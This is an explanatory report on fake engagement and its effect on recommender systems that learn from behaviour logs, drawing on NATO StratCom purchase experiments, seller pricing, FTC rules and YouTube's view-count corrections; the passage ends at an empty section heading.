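# Fake engagement and its effect on systems that learn preferences from behaviour

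## How platforms learn from behaviour, and how fake behaviour enters the record

Fake engagement is activity on an online platform, such as views, likes, follows, plays or votes, that someone produces to change a count or ranking rather than out of interest in the item. It misleads people who trust the numbers, such as a viewer who takes two million plays as a sign of quality. Platforms also use records of behaviour to train the software that decides what to show next, and developers of language models do much the same with users' votes between two answers. In those records, a bought click counts as evidence of what somebody wanted, just as a genuine click does.

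### From a log to a ranking

Recommender systems, which pick items for each user, can learn from two kinds of evidence. Explicit feedback is a preference that the user states, for instance with a star rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as views, clicks or plays, that the platform treats as evidence of preference. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that ratings are often scarce because most users do not consistently take the extra step of giving them. Ordinary use produces large amounts of behavioural data, but this data is ambiguous. A user may click by mistake or buy a present for someone else, and a user who never clicked on an item may never have seen it.

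Platforms learn from a log of behaviour. In the simplest case, each row records which account saw which item, when, and what the account did next. Engineers fit a model to these rows by adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the actions that followed. The outcome that the model has to predict in each row ("clicked" or "did not click") is the label. To build a page for a visitor, the system runs the fitted model on the candidate items and sorts them by the predictions.

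*TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, which has run on all YouTube traffic for over nine months. Its input is up to a few thousand of a user's most recent watches, with details such as watch time, device, and likes or dislikes. To train it, engineers cut off each history at some moment and score the model on the probability it gives to a sample of up to 15 videos that the user watched in the next 24 hours. Watches that rate higher on a measure of satisfaction are more likely to be sampled. Each day the engineers train the model on the newest data, hundreds of millions of examples. Its output goes to the rankers for the home page, the watch page and the feed of Shorts, YouTube's short videos.

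A fake watch that falls before the cut becomes part of the context the model predicts from. If it falls after the cut, it becomes the right answer, and training pushes the model towards predicting that kind of video for anyone with a similar history. Because the model predicts a code shared by videos with similar content, this affects a group of videos rather than just one. A single fake watch has a negligible effect among hundreds of millions of daily examples, so people who fake engagement do it in quantity and concentrate it.

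X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts by a weighted sum. When a user opens the For You feed, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, and a model estimates for each the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, among them a like, a reply and a repost. The base score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

where each p is the estimated probability of one kind of engagement and each w is the weight that X gives to it. X leaves the current weights out of the published code. A documentation file from 2023 put a reply at 27 times a like. With those weights, raising the estimated chance of a reply by one percentage point would do as much for a post as raising the chance of a like by 27 points.

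Behaviour can misrepresent preference even when it comes from a real person reacting honestly to an item. Watch time is the standard measure of interest in short videos, but *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) points out that it also reflects things unrelated to liking, such as the length of the video. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found X's feed treats outrage as interest and fills with content that provokes it.

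Fake engagement adds entries to the record that don't reflect a real reaction to the content. For *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), researchers set up 13 Facebook pages whose description included the words "This is not a real page, so please do not like it." They ordered likes for eight of the pages from like farms, which are businesses that sell likes, and advertised the other five through Facebook. Of the 6,222 likes the pages received, 4,453 came from farms and 1,769 came through Facebook advertising, so a page owner can get meaningless likes without using a farm.

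### One fake view in three records

A bot is a program that acts on a platform through an account or a browser. When a bot opens a video, that one event can add to the public view count, increase the creator's earnings, and enter the log that the platform uses to train its models.

YouTube has different rules for counting public views, views that help a creator qualify to earn, and views billed to advertisers. Since 24 August 2026, a public view has counted from the first frame, even if the video started by itself as someone scrolled. Only "engaged views", in which the viewer clicked or watched past the initial seconds, help a creator qualify to earn (YouTube, 2026). A bot that scrolled past a thousand Shorts could therefore add a public view to each without raising any creator's income. According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, an advertisement in the Shorts feed adds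 a public view as soon as it plays, but a billable view requires a click or at least ten seconds of watching.

YouTube's announcement says nothing about recommendations except that they have not changed, so it is unclear which of the counts they use, if any. The model that Liu and colleagues describe takes individual watches and their length as input, so the count shown on the page may have very little effect on it.

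Platforms also correct their records by removing views or plays they have judged illegitimate. YouTube may slow, freeze or change a count while it checks, and it discards what it calls low-quality playbacks, such as the same video streaming in several windows at once. An artificial stream on Spotify is one that does not reflect a genuine intention to listen. Spotify's *Artificial Streaming* states that once the company detects such a stream, the stream earns no royalties, does not count in public numbers or charts, and does not "positively influence" recommendations.

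These operations are separate, and a platform can do one without the others. In *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams*, Spotify promises to clean the public numbers daily. But Spotify (2025) tells artists that a spike may remain in their private statistics after the company has withheld the royalties and adjusted the public counts. These measures cover only the streams that Spotify detects, and outsiders have little means of checking what it says about recommendations.

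Of the three records, the training log is probably the hardest to repair. The platform can subtract 60 from a counter that is 60 too high, and it can delay a payment until its checks finish. But a model that engineers update every day has already trained on Tuesday's fake views by Wednesday, and its parameters don't store those views separately, so no one can simply delete them. Correcting the counter doesn't change the model. The platform would have to filter out suspicious rows before training, or remove them afterwards and retrain from an earlier version.

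X leaves even less time for corrections. Bekavac and Mayer found that the main pipeline drops every post older than 48 hours before scoring, so a correction on the third day comes too late to affect the post's ranking.

Platforms must also decide whether to remove the fake activity or the account that produced it. *In a World That Counts* (Li, Martinez and colleagues, 2015), a paper on a detection system that Google used at YouTube, describes both approaches. The milder penalty deleted the fake engagement that a detected account had produced that day, but the account could then produce more. Google closed accounts only when it had very high confidence that they faked engagement repeatedly.

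### Where fake engagement comes from

Scripts leave the most regular traces. *Paying for Likes?* (2014), a study of Facebook like farms, found that some sellers hardly tried to hide their activity. Their likes came in bursts from disposable accounts in small, unconnected clusters. In a log, many accounts act on the same few items within a short span. Li and colleagues call this pattern lockstep behaviour, and their system looks for it because people acting independently are very unlikely to produce it.

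Paid workers make fake accounts look more genuine. The New Republic's *How to Make it On Social Media Without Really Trying* describes a 17-year-old in the Philippines who built Facebook profiles by hand, taking about three minutes for each. Every profile had an invented biography and a phone number from a real SIM card. Most went to click farms, which pay people or run many phones to produce engagement to order. Profiles used this way are Sybil accounts, which one operator controls and presents as separate people. Each profile passes the platform's check on its own, but their combined activity may reveal that they are fake, since they like whatever customers have ordered.

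A phone farm uses shelves of handsets in place of people. *Podés estar discutiendo con un teléfono*, in the Argentine newspaper Los Andes, explains that a crude script produces thousands of actions from one account or internet address, while a farm uses physical devices with their own SIM cards, so the platform records thousands of apparent individuals. One warning sign it gives is a post with thousands of likes that almost nobody has saved, shared or answered with anything specific. That sign may be becoming less useful. *Thao túng tương tác mạng xã hội bằng phonefarm tích hợp AI*, from Vietnam's VTC News, describes farms that use generative AI to write comments suited to each post and to spread activity out over time. Both articles rely on what security specialists told reporters, not on measurements, so they are better evidence of how the farms work than of how common they are.

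Hijacked accounts contain both real and fake activity. Nguyễn Minh Đức, who runs the security company CyRadar, told VTC News that some sellers of likes ask customers for a password or an access token, then take over the account and secretly use it to like other people's posts. The log then contains a few fake likes among the owner's long history of real activity. Removing the whole account would punish a victim and discard good data.

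Some real users also trade likes, or act on an item in return for a reward. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) mentions research on ordinary users who agreed to retweet one another to make their posts look popular. The person, the device and most of the account's other activity are real. Only the reason for the click is false, and the log doesn't record it. The reason can also be mixed, since someone may return a favour to a friend whose posts they enjoy.

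When Google's reviewers checked 100 of Li and colleagues' less certain detections by hand, they confirmed 98 as fake and could not settle two. One was a four-month-old account with a mixture of natural and fake-looking comments, which Li and colleagues suggest might have come from a user with an incentive to post. *Paying for Likes?* leaves a similar doubt about the more careful farms, whose likes trickled in from well-connected accounts that could have been real users or well-disguised fakes.

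### Motives and forms of false data

Some people fake engagement to earn money from each play. Streaming services pay out billions of dollars a year, and Spotify says that artificial streams dilute the royalty pool and shift revenue away from legitimate artists. Someone with this motive may not care about the ranking at all, and would then be damaging the training log only as a by-product.

*Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* explains why people who want visibility target rankings. Ranking algorithms favour popular items because platforms treat popularity as a proxy for quality, so anyone who can inflate an item's popularity gains exposure. A market has grown up to sell this inflation.

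Other people fake engagement to harm a rival. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on paid groups of reviewers who tried to promote or demote products on Amazon. In principle, someone could also buy fake plays for a rival's track to get it penalised. Spotify may remove a heavily manipulated track from its playlists or from the service altogether, and a log records which track received the plays but not who paid for them.

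The most common form of false data is the added positive, a click or a like that no interested person made. Suppose an item has had 40 clicks in 1,000 showings, a click rate of 4%. If someone adds 60 showings, each with a fake click, the estimated rate rises to 100 clicks in 1,060 showings, or about 9.4%. The fakes make up under 6% of the showings but 60% of the clicks, and the item now looks more than twice as attractive as it is. If the item had started with 40,000 clicks in a million showings, the same 60 fake clicks would have raised the rate only from 4% to 4.006%. New and obscure items are therefore the easiest to promote with fake clicks, because they have few showings. If the platform deletes the 60 fake clicks in the first example but keeps their showings, the estimate falls to about 3.8%, slightly below the true rate.

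False data can also lower an item's estimated appeal. In the example, another 1,000 showings to accounts that never click would halve the estimate from 4% to 2%, because a plain click rate counts every showing without a click as evidence of indifference. Some systems also use explicit signs of dislike. PPC Land, a trade publication, lists "not interested", mute, block and report among the actions that X's ranking model predicts, and one operator with many accounts could fake these as easily as any other action.

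The last form of fake behaviour creates a false link between items. Many sites learn which items are related from the people who viewed both, and show the results as "people also viewed". Fake accounts that open a popular item and then an obscure one add false evidence that the two are related. Each page's click rate can still look normal, because the false information is in the pairing.

Researchers who study learning from faulty data use the term "random corruption" for wrong labels that arise by chance, as when a thumb slips on a screen. They use "adversarial corruption" for wrong labels that someone has chosen to change what the system learns, such as 60 clicks on the same item.

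## Buying engagement to test the platforms: the NATO StratCom experiments

Researchers outside a platform usually have to guess which likes are fake. If they buy the likes themselves, they know which are fake and can track what happens to them. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom), a NATO-accredited research body in Riga, has run experiments this way since 2019. *Falling Behind* (Bay and Fredheim, 2019) describes the first round, in which the centre spent €300 on comments, likes, views and followers for 105 posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Most of the posts came from profiles the researchers had invented, and the rest were old, apolitical messages such as New Year's greetings. Hardly anyone else would have reacted to these posts, so nearly all the new engagement was bought. Four weeks later, about four in five of the purchases were still online.

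### The 2025 round

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the sixth round, which ran from September to November 2025. The team registered 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, the Russian network VKontakte and, for the first time, Bluesky. They published 126 non-political posts from these accounts and ordered engagement for them from commercial providers. The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, as well as followers. The team identified 30,011 fake accounts behind the deliveries. Each delivered an average of only 2.4 likes, comments or shares, leaving out views, which are hard to trace to an account.

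The total cost is unclear. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give €252 as the price of these deliveries in their main text, but as the price of a separate test with advertisements in their summary. The summary fits better, because the advertising test cost €251, with €130 for the campaigns and €121 for comments. The main order would then have no stated price, though ten payments to ten providers mentioned elsewhere, worth about $230 in total, may have covered it. The comment totals are also so close, at 17,553 in the main test and 17,442 in the advertising test, that one may include the other. On any reading, the two tests together cost a few hundred euros.

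The table shows the percentage of bought engagement still online after four weeks in each round since 2020. The last column gives the percentage of fake accounts that were gone after five weeks in 2025.

| Platform | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Accounts removed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 74.23 | 83.43 | 82.27 | 61.91 | 43.41 | 82 |
| YouTube | 97.17 | 92.38 | 90.00 | 78.71 | 56.20 | 55 |
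| VKontakte | – | 99.96 | 99.92 | 99.32 | 70.35 | 96 |
| Facebook | 96.53 | 98.52 | 99.49 | 93.48 | 79.40 | 39 |
| Instagram | 91.80 | 96.01 | 99.94 | 98.62 | 84.03 | 22 |
| TikTok | 99.69 | 84.77 | 97.33 | 99.85 | 68.13 or 83.13 | 4 |
| Bluesky | – | – | – | – | 100.00 | 55 |

TikTok has two figures because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give 68.13% in their table and 83.13% in their text, and it isn't possible to tell which is right. In the text, they group TikTok with Instagram as a weak performer, which only makes sense with the higher figure, since 68% would put TikTok ahead of both Facebook and VKontakte. But they also name TikTok among the platforms whose overall scores improved most, which fits the lower figure.

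Every platform that NATO StratCom COE had tested before did better at removing fake engagement in 2025 than in 2024. The centre's report on the 2024 round had called removal largely ineffective, with X as the only real exception. Some of the improvement may have come from the sellers rather than the platforms, because the team widened its pool of providers to ten and bought more. Despite the improvement, X was the only platform in 2025 where less than half of the purchases survived.

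The researchers also paid the platforms directly to advertise AI-generated posts, using ready-made fake advertising accounts they had bought for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and one they set up by hand on X. The €130 they spent on campaigns brought 206,234 views and 200 likes. Because the platforms showed the posts to their own users, many of the views were probably by real people, and a search for fake viewers would miss these views. The researchers bought comments for the advertisements too. Instagram ended up with 340% of the number ordered, X with about 25%, YouTube with 21%, Facebook with under 1% and TikTok with none.

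### Closed accounts whose likes remain

The VKontakte result matters most for training data. The platform removed 96% of the fake accounts, more than any other, yet 70.35% of the fake engagement stayed. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues confirm that engagement from deleted bots remained active. If each account had delivered the same amount of engagement, the surviving 4% would have produced only 4 of every 100 fake actions, and about 66 of the 70 that remained would have come from deleted accounts. The true split could be different, because some accounts may have been more active than others and the team checked the accounts a week later than the engagement. On Bluesky, over half of the fake accounts disappeared, but all of the fake engagement stayed.

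The experiment covers only what outsiders can see, which excludes the data VKontakte's recommender learns from. But if engineers train a model on the fake engagement a closed account left behind, that engagement still affects the model, and closing the account has only prevented more of it. Bay and Fredheim had already listed the removal of a closed account's traces as a separate test in 2019, and noted that not all platforms managed it.

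This also makes the number of accounts closed a poor measure of how clean the data are, though it is the one platforms tend to publish. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, shortly before Bay and Fredheim found that most of the engagement they had bought was still in place.

TikTok has the opposite pattern. It closed 4% of the fake accounts but removed either 17% or 32% of the engagement, depending on which figure is right. It seems to have deleted some of the fake activity and left most of the accounts alone, like Google's milder penalty at YouTube.

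Four weeks is also a long time to allow for removing fake engagement when engineers may update a model every day. On average, sellers delivered 76.5% of an order within 72 hours, down from about 96% in 2024. Delivery is still fast compared with removal, but the centre treats the slowdown as a sign of better defences, because sellers have to spread their activity out to avoid detection.

Five weeks after the purchase, the team reported a sample of the fake accounts, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them. X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%, perhaps because their detection systems had already missed the accounts that were still open by then. The researchers also sent TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, and TikTok cleaned up only those.

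### What sellers charge

Prices are fairly easy to measure because sellers post them online. The most systematic record is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the price of getting a fake account past a phone check. Its findings appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Mapping the online manipulation economy*. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). SIM farms, which hold thousands of real or virtual SIM cards, sell access to these codes. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors and chose a few large ones that make their prices and stock freely available to software. A script collects both figures, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to vendors with more stock.

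In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attributed the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

Providers of account verification differ widely in how often they deliver a working account. The Cambridge team's attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If verification is listed at ten cents and the buyer also pays for failed attempts, a working account costs about 48 cents from the first provider and 11 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from virtual SIMs, which many platforms now recognise and block.

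Prices also move with demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suggest this is because WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number with a country code, so a campaign needs local numbers, whereas a Facebook account registered in one country works as well in another. Price is therefore harder to use as a measure of a platform's defences, since it can rise because of better security or more customers.

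The engagement itself is also cheap. *Fake engagement* (Surfshark, 2026) lists August 2026 prices from two web shops. Per thousand, views cost between $1.40 on TikTok and $6.70 on YouTube, likes cost roughly $10 to $25, and positive comments cost $93 on YouTube and $287 on Facebook. Surfshark sells privacy software and looked at only two shops, so these are examples rather than market averages. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 could buy 156,000 views on X, or about six euro cents per thousand. Surfshark's lowest price for views on any platform is nearly twenty times that, so many buyers evidently pay far more than they need to.

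### How much they sell

Sales are much harder to measure than prices. Vendors of phone verifications list their stock, which does not show how much they sell. The same SIM card may also appear in many listings, because one card can be used for hundreds of platforms.

The number of shops selling fake engagement doesn't show how much they sell. Kalameyets, Owens and colleagues (2026), in *Accountability Gaps in the Fake Follower Market*, scanned search engines in 24 countries twice and found more than 2,000 such shops among 30,000 search results. Sergeeva (2025), in *Fake Likes, Real Risks*, presented a survey of 881 shops aimed at the EU market and found major gaps between what they promised and what they delivered. Two shops may also have the same supplier. Bay and Fredheim noted that European providers often resold Russian services.

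One part of the trade did leave a public record of orders. For *A black market for upvotes and likes*, Héder (2018) recorded every public job he could find between February 2016 and February 2017 on microworkers.com, a site where customers hire people for tiny tasks. He counted 7,426 campaigns with 1,856,316 tasks, of which 89.7% were for online promotion. More than a million of the tasks paid between five and ten cents. Customers bought 77,104 Reddit upvotes for less than $5,500, and one bought 2,290 YouTube accounts with their passwords for about $252.

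The largest group of tasks in Héder's data tried to manipulate search rankings directly. Customers paid workers to search for a given phrase, click on a chosen result and, in one typical job, stay on the page for a minute. The 577,444 tasks that involved searching cost about $47,000. As Héder points out, paying for this only makes sense if the customer believes that search engines learn from clicks. More than 10,000 tasks promoted the Wikipedia page of a business executive who shared his name with a famous American football player. The page later came first in a Google search for the name, though Héder could not establish that the campaign caused this.

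His figures for each platform add up to about $208,000 for the year, before the site's fee. This is a minimum for one website, because he could not see invitation-only jobs. Other sites broker the same kind of work.

Payments offer another way to estimate volume. For the 2025 StratCom experiment, Latvia's financial intelligence unit traced the ten cryptocurrency payments that the researchers had made. Six disappeared into the wallets of payment services that pool many customers' money. The other four led to addresses that the unit could connect to a seller, and it added up everything those addresses had received:

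| Seller | First payment seen | Payments | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|
| RU1 | September 2023 | 681 | $265,261 |
| UK2 | July 2023 | 1,307 | $123,714 |
| US1 | April 2023 | 42 | $36,152 |
| UK1 | January 2025 | 77 | $7,808 |

The labels are code names and may not match where the sellers are. The totals to October 2025 add up to about $433,000. They probably understate the sellers' income, because a seller can easily create new addresses and can also take payment in other ways. For US1 and RU1, the unit inferred from the pattern of payments that the address belonged to the seller. The start date for RU1 is also uncertain, because the publication's summary gives November 2023.

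Devumi, a US seller of followers and views, was far larger than all four together. It took in about $15 million, according to a New York Times report cited in Search Engine Journal's *Selling Likes and Followers Has Been Ruled Illegal by the FTC*. Any total for the market is a guess, because sellers range in size from under $8,000 to $15 million and there is no list of how many there are of each size.

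For the same reason, worldwide loss figures from companies that sell fraud protection should carry little weight. Such a company may have good data on fake traffic among its own customers, but to estimate a global loss it has to assume that everyone else is similarly affected. It also has to put a value on each fake view. The 156,000 views that €10 buys on X would be worth €780 at an assumed advertising rate of €5 per thousand, which is 78 times the seller's price. The company chooses which value to use, and it benefits from a larger loss figure.

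### What the law covers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first case against a seller of fake followers in 2019. It alleged that Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers and made over 32,000 sales of fake YouTube views. These numbers mostly misled the clients and audiences of Devumi's customers, rather than the customers themselves. The FTC therefore argued that supplying someone with the means to deceive others is itself a deceptive practice. Devumi's owner settled, so no court ruled on that argument. He accepted a ban on selling social media influence and a $2.5 million judgment. He had to pay only $250,000 of it, but would owe the rest if he was found to have misstated his finances.

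Section 465.8 of the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024, bans buying and selling fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, views, plays and likes. The law firm BCLP explains in *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators* that the ban applies to buyers and sellers who knew or should have known that the indicator was fake. It must also be possible to use the indicator to misrepresent someone's influence or importance for a commercial purpose. FTC staff say that advertising agencies and public relations firms can be liable too.

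That definition fits a musician who buys plays to look popular better than it fits someone who buys engagement to influence an algorithm. The purpose of the paid searches that Héder recorded is to change what a ranking system learns. They do not add to any public count of followers or likes, so they may well fall outside section 465.8.

Enforcement has been light so far. On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls the first public enforcement action under the rule. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) is mostly about reviews, but it also reminds recipients that nobody may buy or sell fake indicators. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) stresses that the letters are not findings of violations, and puts the maximum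 penalty at $53,088 per violation. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) still focused on the same ten letters in August 2026, which suggests that no prominent case had followed.

The Dutch consumer authority, ACM, acted against buyers earlier. In late 2021 it confronted six influencers who had bought fake likes on a large scale, and all six stopped. In early 2022 it warned tens of thousands of other buyers that they were misleading consumers and risked fines. ACM has also acted against sellers.

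Governments can also target the supply of accounts. According to the University of Cambridge, the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms in April 2025, though the university wrote that December as if the law had not yet taken effect. Russia's ban on registering accounts for others gives an early indication of what such laws can do. After the ban, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

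Payment companies are another possible target. The seller RU1 probably operates from Russia and appears to receive money through Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. EU sanctions restrict such services for Russian residents, so Binance could be in breach, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues caution that this depends on who owns the wallet and which Binance company provides it. Kalameyets and colleagues found that many shops use mainstream payment processors and are easy to find through the major search engines. They argue that EU rules already cover much of the harm, but don't make clear what platforms, search engines and other intermediaries must each do about it. In their view, the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, could settle this, but there is not yet any guidance for applying it to this market.

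## YouTube's corrections of view counts

The NATO StratCom purchases give a rough idea of how many fake views survive on YouTube, but they show little about when YouTube removes the rest. A fake view that YouTube removes after six days has still inflated the public count for that time, and may also have been in the data used to train the recommender.

### From the 301 pause to periodic audits

Until August 2015, the public view counter on a fast-rising YouTube video would stop at about 301 while YouTube ran a statistical check for bots. Ted Hamilton of YouTube explained the pause in Numberphile's online interview *Why do YouTube views freeze at 301?*, which the Irish news site The Journal summarised. YouTube went on recording new views during the check but didn't show them, so the number could jump by thousands overnight. After the pause was dropped, YouTube counted the views it trusted straight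 away and kept reviewing the rest, as Snyder (2015) reported in Fortune.

Most of the views YouTube removed in December 2012 weren't fake, though journalists and researchers often cite the removal as its great purge of fake views. Gizmodo reported that Universal's channel had lost 1 billion views and SonyBMG's 851 million within two days, and that YouTube alleged the counts had been artificially inflated. The Daily Dot quoted a YouTube engineer who told angry users that the removal was "an enforcement of our view count policy."

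Techdirt's *No, The Major Labels Didn't Fake 2 Billion YouTube Views* (2012) corrected the story days later, relying on Billboard's reporting. Over three years the labels had moved thousands of videos to Vevo, a music channel they jointly owned, and YouTube had just stopped counting views of videos no longer live on the old channels. It removed only about 1.5 million of the labels' views as spam, less than 0.1% of the total. Even so, the two main academic studies of YouTube's corrections both repeat the 2 billion figure as an example of action against fake views, although a drop in a view count doesn't show why YouTube removed the views.

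YouTube faced a surge of fake traffic in 2013. According to The New York Times' *The Flourishing Business of Fake YouTube Views*, published in 2018, bots posing as people at one point produced as much traffic as real visitors. Some employees feared that the fraud detection system would start classifying fake traffic as real and real traffic as fake, a prospect engineers called "the Inversion". The fear makes sense for any detector that looks for unusual behaviour, because it learns what is usual from the traffic itself. If bots supply half the traffic and act more alike than people do, their behaviour can become the norm and make real visitors look unusual. Fake engagement can therefore corrupt the detector as well as the recommender. YouTube attributed the surge to an attack on the site, and its engineers found fixes that reduced it.

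YouTube already scanned views for spam immediately after they occurred. In February 2014 it announced that it would also audit videos' view counts periodically and remove fraudulent views "as new evidence comes to light." The audits let YouTube catch fake views it initially missed, but they also mean that a view can count for some time before YouTube rejects it. The company expected the audits to affect no more than a "minuscule fraction" of videos.

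In 2018 YouTube told The New York Times that its teams worked to keep fake views below 1% of the total, but would not say how many it blocked. The newspaper pointed out that 1% of billions of views a day could still be tens of millions. A Times reporter bought thousands of views from nine sellers, and nearly all of them arrived within about two weeks. YouTube replied that the sellers had exploited two weaknesses it had already fixed. The reporter ordered again from six of the sellers the same day, and four delivered in full within a week. Devumi, the seller that the FTC later pursued, had sold 196 million YouTube views over three years, and nearly all of them remained on the site.

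YouTube's current help page for creators, *Invalid traffic on your videos*, gives no newer percentage. YouTube acknowledges there that it can detect some kinds of invalid traffic only after it has occurred.

### Two counters for the same views

Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals*, tested the view counters of YouTube, Dailymotion, Vimeo, Myvideo.de and TV UOL by uploading their own videos and using a program to watch them. They gave the videos random strings of characters as titles so that real people would not come across them, and 209 such videos on YouTube attracted only 21 outside views in three months.

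In the first test, the program played a video 100, 400 or 500 times a day from a single internet address. No address in the team's records of real home users had requested one video more than 100 times in a day, so these views should have been easy to spot. YouTube excluded them from its public view count. Dailymotion counted nearly all of them at the lowest rate and 85% at the highest, and the other three sites counted more than 95%.

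A strict counter may also reject views by real people. Marciel and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and paid other viewers through a crowdsourcing site. YouTube left out 2.4% of the volunteers' views and 10.3% of the paid viewers' views. The researchers count both groups as real users and treat both figures as errors. But a paid viewer has no interest in the video, and YouTube's own rules treat paid traffic as invalid. If the paid views are invalid, the problem is instead that YouTube counted about 90% of them.

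Most surprisingly, YouTube accepted far more fake views in the count that determines payment than in its public count. The team enrolled videos in each site's advertising programme, and its software played each advertisement and video to the end. YouTube's public counter accepted 7% of these fake views, while its paid counter accepted 82%. On Dailymotion the paid counter was stricter, accepting 72% against the public counter's 97%, as one would expect when advertisers' money is at stake.

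YouTube's support staff had told users that such gaps arise when someone watches the advertisement but not the video, which could not explain this result because the program had watched both. The figures were still the same more than 11 months later, so no audit had closed the gap by then.

To see whether YouTube charged advertisers for fake views, the team then bought advertisements on its own videos. For two of the videos, YouTube charged €5.65 for 91 fake advertisement views but publicly showed only 25 views. It had not refunded the money after eight months. For two others, YouTube noticed the activity within five days, suspended the video owner's advertising account and refunded €4.85. The sums were tiny and the campaign was unusual, so the experiment shows that YouTube could charge for fake views it had left out of the public count, but not how often it did.

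YouTube accepted that the results were valid. It now says that it doesn't charge advertisers for invalid traffic it detects, or refunds them where it can, and that it may withhold a creator's payment for up to 90 days while it investigates. The experiments are too old to show how well these measures work today. They remain the clearest evidence that YouTube can treat the same view as valid in one record and invalid in another, so it is risky to assume that the training log matches the public counter.

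### Reconstructing removals from falling counts

*Fake views removal and popularity on YouTube* (Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of YouTube's corrections, followed 1,064 French news and politics channels, from television stations to activist groups, without using fake views of its own. YouTube's interface for researchers gives only a video's current total, with no history or record of removals, so the team requested each video's total every hour during its first week. They did this for 270,133 videos between January 2021 and May 2022.

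Nobody can unwatch a video, so a falling count means that YouTube has removed views. But the count shows only the net change:

change in count = new views − removed views

If a video gains 100 views in an hour and YouTube removes 300, the count falls by only 200, so a third of the removal doesn't show. If the video gains 500 views instead, the count rises by 200 and none of the removal shows.

To measure how many removed views hourly data misses, Castaldo and colleagues checked the view counts of 1,934 videos every five minutes for two weeks in February 2022. They treated the removals visible in the five-minute data as the true ones and looked for ways to recover them from hourly data. A simple rule takes the fall in an hour's count and adds the smaller of the gains in the hours before and after, because new views probably hid part of the removal. If the count falls by 200 and the neighbouring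 hours gained 40 and 60, the rule estimates 240 removed views.

This rule misses removals in hours when the count still rose. To find those, the team trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort cases into groups. It uses the 12 hours on either side, the time of day and the age of the video to flag hours when YouTube probably removed views. If it flags an hour with a gain of 100 views between two hours with gains of 300, the same rule gives an estimate of 200 removed views.

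| Error against the five-minute record | Falling counts only | Simple rule | Classifier and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed views missed | 55.66% | 42.31% | 31.06% |
| Removed views wrongly added | 0% | 1.25% | 8.97% |
| Removal events missed | 61.12% | 61.12% | 29.31% |
| Removal events wrongly added | 0% | 0% | 4.06% |

(The text of the study gives 29.31% for missed views as well, apparently by copying the figure for missed events.)

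With this method, Castaldo and colleagues found corrections on 90% of the channels and 78.5% of the videos. These corrections removed about 22.5 million views, or 0.5% of the total. The errors in the table suggest that the method finds only about 78% of the views actually removed, after allowing for those it wrongly adds. If that held for the whole dataset, YouTube would have removed about 29 million views, still well under 1% of the total.

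The share of videos with corrected view counts is less stable across versions of the study. An earlier version, *Fakes views, real trends*, reported corrections on half the videos. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues, 2022) reported 61%, and the final version reported 78.5%. Yet the last two versions give the same total of 22.5 million removed views. Either the better classifier mostly found very small corrections, or the team did not update the total.

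YouTube had predicted that a minuscule fraction of videos would need correcting, but 78.5% did. Very small corrections would also explain this difference. More than 80% of the removed views came from a fifth of the videos. The other four-fifths therefore lost about 20 views each on average, which may be little more than the routine removal of duplicate playbacks.

YouTube corrected some channels' view counts far more than others. On the 20 most popular channels, which were mainly traditional media, it removed views equal to between 0.1% and 0.17% of real ones. On the most corrected channels, mostly YouTubers with far smaller audiences, the figure reached 40%. The overall rate of 0.5% is therefore a poor guide to how much fake views might distort any one channel's record.

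The 0.5% also does not confirm YouTube's claim to keep fake views below 1%, because Castaldo and colleagues measured the views YouTube removed, while the claim is about the fake views that remain. If YouTube's detectors missed every fake view, the study would find no corrections.

### When the corrections come

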